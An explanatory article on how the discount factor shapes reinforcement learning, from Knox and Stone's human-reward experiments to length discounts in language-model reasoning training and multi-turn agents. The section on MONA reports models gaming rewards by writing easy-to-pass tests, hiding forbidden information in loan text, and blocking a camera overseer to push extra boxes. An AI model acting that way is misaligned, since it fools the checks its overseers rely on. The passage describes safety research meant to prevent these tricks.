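Knox and Stone first tested this with 19 reward models that trainers had produced for the mountain car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on these models at fifteen discount factors and stopped any episode that reached 400 steps. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. For every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per episode than the agent at γ = 0. All five of the agents they watched at γ = 1 were moving in loops.

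The trainers in that test had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and they might have rewarded a more patient agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a new experiment in which 42 trainers taught agents that already used their assigned γ. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 positions, and the shortest path took 19 moves. Success again fell as γ rose. The drop from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 but not at 0.7. Trainers adapted somewhat, and most of those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or above gave more punishment than praise. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

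### What a high γ teaches

Besides lowering γ, a designer can stop the circling by changing what happens at the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) returned the agent to the start after each arrival and had it learn as if the task had never ended, so reaching the goal no longer cut off its praise. In an endless run, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a general excess of praise should do less harm. Trainers were about equally successful with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.

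The agents trained with γ = 0.99 also learned more about where the goal was. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from ten positions off the shortest path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent with γ = 0 learns only which moves its trainer likes, so the trainer has to teach it every part of the route.

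This advantage may be hard to keep in larger tasks. The successful agents updated the values of all 30 states about forty times per move, which is impossible with millions of states. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated states near the agent, the average time to first reach the goal at γ = 0.99 rose from 93 moves to 272. They suspect that the praise made familiar states look better than unexplored ones, whose values were still zero.

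In another version of the task, a pit was closer to the start than the goal was. When episodes ended at the pit or the goal, the algorithm with local updates did better than the thorough one, possibly because it was worse at finding loops that earned praise. Knox and Stone recommend low discount factors for present applications. For research into more capable agents, they recommend high discount factors in tasks that continue after the goal.

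### Approval for one step at a time

A trainer who praises a step towards the goal has already considered where the step leads, so the agent doesn't need a long horizon of its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base a safety method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), on this idea.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps look harmless but set up a reward that the designer never meant to give. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) gives each action credit only for the reward at its own step. That reward includes an overseer's score for how good the action seems for the future, given before the result is known. If the score depended on the result, the agent could again learn to produce results that mislead the overseer.

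The corridor with rising costs shows why this can work even at γ = 0. Moving left and moving right from a given position cost the same, so the costs alone give an agent with γ = 0 no reason to prefer either. If the overseer instead scores each action as minus the total cost of taking it and then walking to the door, a step right from position 0 scores −15 and a push against the wall scores −16. The agent therefore steps right, and choosing the highest-scoring action at each later position takes it to the door.

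The scores already account for the future, so they suit only an agent that doesn't add them up over time. An agent with a high γ would count the future again on every move, which is the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the model's choice of tests gets no credit for the program's later success, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. In another, a language model prepares a loan application for a later decision and can use the text to pass on hidden information about the applicant that the decision is not supposed to use. The third is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera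 watches. An agent with a long horizon can block the camera with a box and then push in extra boxes. MONA prevented tricks of this kind that ordinary training produced, without the overseer having to recognise them.

Training with MONA lowers the measured reward in the grid because the agent gives up the extra boxes, as the designer wants it to. But the agent will also miss a good plan if the overseer can't see the merit of the plan's first step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might discover the plan from its results. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step.

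The agent also depends on the overseer's judgement at every point. If the overseer of the corridor mistakenly preferred a step left at position 3, a robot with γ = 0 would walk to position 3, step back to 2 and repeat this forever, even if every other score were right.

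## What happens when language models are trained with a discount?

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems, every token is a move, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a special token that ends the run. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is a goal-reaching task with an arrival bonus, and the goal may be thousands of moves away. Without a discount, the expected return is the model's accuracy. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) write in *GEM*, a collection of practice environments for language-model agents, that successful training of this kind tends to use γ = 1.

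With a lower γ, a correct answer is worth less the longer it is. Designers may want that, because every token costs computing time. But suppose a model can choose between a careful method, which takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90 per cent of the time, and a quick one, which takes 200 tokens and is right 45 per cent of the time:

| γ | Careful method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.06 |
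| 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.9995 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

At γ = 0.999, the quick method earns the highest discounted return even though it is half as accurate. The robot at the staircase took the same kind of gamble, but to save a few moves instead of 800 tokens. The slower method becomes the better choice once γ rises above about 0.9991, where γ⁸⁰⁰ = 0.5. Even at γ = 0.9999, a 200-token method would earn more than the slower one if it were right more than 83 per cent of the time.

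### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens as γ approaches one. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of tokens in the correct ones. The value of a policy is then approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

Length affects the objective only through a term multiplied by 1−γ. When γ is close enough to one, length therefore matters only when comparing equally accurate policies.

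This approximation is off by at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the token limit. For H = 2,048, which Ayoub and colleagues used in some of their training, the bound is 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it is 2.1, which is more than any policy can earn. At that γ, the approximation puts the careful method's value at 0.0009, but the true value is 0.33. The approximation is reliable only if the effective horizon is much longer than the answers.

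The approximation leads to a theorem that Blackwell optimal policies put accuracy first and length second, even within a restricted set of policies. The restriction matters because a neural network can't represent every possible policy. If the set is finite, each question has a threshold below one for the discount factor, and the highest threshold in a finite collection of questions works for all of them. A model in training can assign probabilities to tokens in infinitely many ways, but the result applies to a deployed model that always picks the most probable token, because it has only finitely many possible policies.

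Ayoub and colleagues conclude that answers can get shorter without losing accuracy, down to a limit that depends on the problem and the model. Their theorem doesn't locate that limit. Their bound on the threshold for γ adapts Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula, which required a γ within 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ of one for a corridor with only six states. A language model has far more states, because every possible text is a separate state.

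A designer may not want accuracy to take strict priority either. Suppose the quick method were right 89.9 per cent of the time and the careful one 90 per cent. The Blackwell optimal policy would still write 1,000 tokens, and γ would have to exceed 0.9999986 for the careful method to have the higher discounted return. Many designers would accept a loss of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy to make answers a fifth as long.

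### Discounting only the reasoning

Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount for the tokens of the final answer, and they did not discount a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With this discount, the model sometimes left out markers that the checker needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from a long number.

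A discount can also make a model collapse into very short answers. If the policy changes too quickly, the model learns to stop early and loses the ability to reason. To slow the policy's change, Ayoub and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. They periodically replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can drift over a long training run. They report no comparison with and without the penalty, so its contribution is unclear.

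They trained four models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. Because discounted runs produce shorter answers, they adjusted the number of answers where necessary so that both versions learned from a similar number of tokens. These are some of the results:

| Model and problems | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
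|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these five cases, and accuracy stayed about the same in all but two, both with Phi-4. On the Olympiad problems, Phi-4 lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy while its answers became a third shorter. Its large percentage-point rise on AIME 2025 amounts to only 1.6 more correct answers per attempt, because that competition has 30 problems.

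The table shows results for a well-chosen discount, so a designer who picked one arbitrarily might not get the same results. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and kept those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's training accuracy. Of these, they reported the one that gave the shortest answers, but they didn't state its γ. They recommend searching for the lowest γ that preserves training accuracy.

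In a sweep of discount factors with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy. All the models tested were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A larger model with much longer chains of reasoning would need a discount factor γ closer to one to keep the same effective horizon relative to the length of its answers.

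### When every answer is correct

On the chain of fifty states, small differences in value got lost among the errors of the learning algorithm. GRPO can do the reverse and turn a tiny difference into a full-sized signal. For each question it samples a group of answers and gives each one an *advantage*,

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable. Here are two groups of eight answers at γ = 0.9999:

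| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers of 200 tokens, four wrong answers | 0.9802 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Four correct answers of 200 tokens, four correct answers of 210 tokens | 0.9802 and 0.9792 | +1 and −1 |

In the second group, a correct answer that is ten tokens longer gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the first group. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the normalization-amplification problem and argue that it diverts training from harder problems to small savings in length. Without a discount, all eight rewards in the second group would be 1 and the group would have no effect.

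Moving γ closer to one barely helps. At γ = 0.99999 the rewards differ by a tenth as much, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages are still about +1 and −1. The amplification fades only when the standard deviation is as small as the constant that GRPO adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Groups in which every answer is correct are also common once a model is good. If it is right 91 per cent of the time, at least 47 per cent of its groups of eight will be entirely correct.

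The theorem of Ayoub and colleagues therefore doesn't apply directly to GRPO with this division. It concerns policies that maximise the discounted return, to which saving ten tokens adds about 0.001.

Other work on GRPO supports the arithmetic. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares 0/1 rewards with fractional ones. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes little. When rewards are averaged over the votes of 40 people, the division can make a one-vote difference between answers count as much as a 40-vote difference.

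The harm in practice is less certain. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, training with fractional rewards broke down on one model after about 850 steps but worked on another with a control on length. The paper describes the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested 0/1 rewards on a model with about a billion parameters. A variant that drops both the division and GRPO's adjustment for the length of each answer scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, compared with 52.6 for the standard version. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

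*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this more cleanly with graded rewards. It trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it for accurate probabilities, with and without the division. The division made the probabilities steadily worse, mostly by pushing them too close to 0 or 1, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division. Discounted rewards for correct answers are also graded, so these results are more relevant to them than results from 0/1 rewards.

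Kassenaar and colleagues subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the table's second group, the advantages then shrink to about ±0.0005, compared with ±0.49 in the first. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), several popular variants of GRPO differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation, so a designer who adds a discount should check which variant the software uses.

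Kassenaar and colleagues also object that one discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. Their model starts each response by choosing one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer is 1.3 × γᴷ in the quickest mode, 1.2 × γᴷ in the next and a constant 1 in the longest, where K is the number of tokens after that choice. Their published rewards imply that γ is about 0.99984 in the quickest mode and 0.99994 in the next. The quickest mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and the longest mode does beyond about 3,000. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, average length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 and accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. Hard limits on the length of the two shorter modes and a term that keeps all three in use also affected these results.

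### Penalties on length

Many methods add a length penalty to the reward instead of multiplying it by γᴷ. *DLER* (2025) describes a simpler version in which any response longer than a fixed limit earns no reward. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a small enough penalty per token puts accuracy first and length second, as a γ close to one does.

With larger penalties, the two approaches give different results. A discount leaves a wrong answer at 0 however long it is, whereas a penalty on every token makes a long wrong answer worse than a short one. Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens and the model solves it 5 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the expected reward for an attempt is 0.045. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, it is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model does better to give up at once, like the agent that jumped into the pit. Penalising only correct answers removes this incentive,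 but a penalty proportional to length can still make a very long correct answer score lower than a wrong one. Discounting by γᴷ avoids this because the reward for a correct answer always stays above 0.

Each additional token also lowers the discounted reward by less than the one before. At γ = 0.999, going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the value of a final reward of 1 by 0.19, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.001. The penalty in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) is designed to have a similar shape, so that the model can still reason at length about difficult questions.

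Group normalisation also causes problems for penalties. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group with 15 correct answers out of 16. The one wrong answer lowers the mean by only a sixteenth, so a correct answer gets a negative advantage if its length penalty is much larger than that. *SmartThinker* (2026) adjusts the strength of its length reward to keep correct answers from getting negative advantages. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which preserves more distinctions between answers. If applied to a length reward, however, this method would produce full-sized length signals in mixed groups too, unless the designer gave that reward a small weight.

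### Discounts across turns

A model that uses tools works in turns. In each turn it writes a command and sees the result. A designer can apply γ once per turn instead of once per token. The usual way of applying GRPO to such tasks treats the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this fixes γ at 1, which they regard as a drawback. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with another algorithm that allows any γ. In one of their games, the model has to guess a number from 1 to 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. The discount suits this game because the designer also wants the model to finish in fewer guesses.

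Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used the lowest discount factor in this group of studies to train *Kevin*, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. In each turn, the model writes a kernel and sees test results. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. Baronio and colleagues first tried giving each turn only its own score, but then a poor early kernel got no credit for leading to a good one. Giving every turn the best score of the run ignored what each turn had contributed.

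They then rewarded each turn with either the sum or the largest of its own score and the discounted scores of later turns, at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8. The sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, although the largest score with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. For the final model they used the sum, γ = 0.4 and four turns. At that γ, a failed first attempt still earns 0.52 if the next turn produces a kernel that scores 1.3.

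| Best of 16 runs on each task | Correct | Average speed relative to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56% | 0.53 |
| Trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85 |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 |

Baronio and colleagues didn't test γ = 1, so the comparison doesn't show that discounting itself helped. A horizon of less than two turns is workable here because the model is rewarded for a good kernel in the same turn it writes it. They also tried penalizing the length of each response, which made the model worse. According to *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), the state of the art is now a later system, CUDA Agent, rather than Kevin.

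Discounting did much more damage in tasks that need many turns. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, *ProCredit* reran the checks that decide success and rewarded any increase in the share passed. A fully successful run earned a further 1 at the end. The share passed acts as a potential that doesn't return to zero at the end, so partial completion earns a bonus. Every successful run still scores at least 1 more than any failed one.

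They compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95 per turn, with three training runs for each setting:

| Model size | Tasks completed at γ = 1 | Tasks completed at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". An extra turn lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5 per cent of the discounted value of the rewards still to come, even if the extra turn is a necessary check. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2 turns and succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time at γ = 1, compared with 24.1 turns and 9.8 per cent at γ = 0.95.

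Much of the pressure towards short runs came from groups in which every run succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of these groups. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, the figure was 5 to 16 per cent. They did not divide this part of the credit by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so a strong discount can favour short runs too much even without that amplification. When they discounted only the all-successful groups, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 73.6 per cent of tasks, about halfway between the results for the two settings in the table.

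GiGPO, an earlier method for training agents, also uses a γ of 0.95 by default. According to Ma and colleagues, its developers adopted that value without comparing alternatives. When Ma and colleagues ran GiGPO at γ = 1 with the same progress rewards, the largest model completed 74.4 per cent of tasks, up from 57.0, and the middle one completed 75.3 per cent, up from 69.8. The smallest model's completion rate hardly changed.
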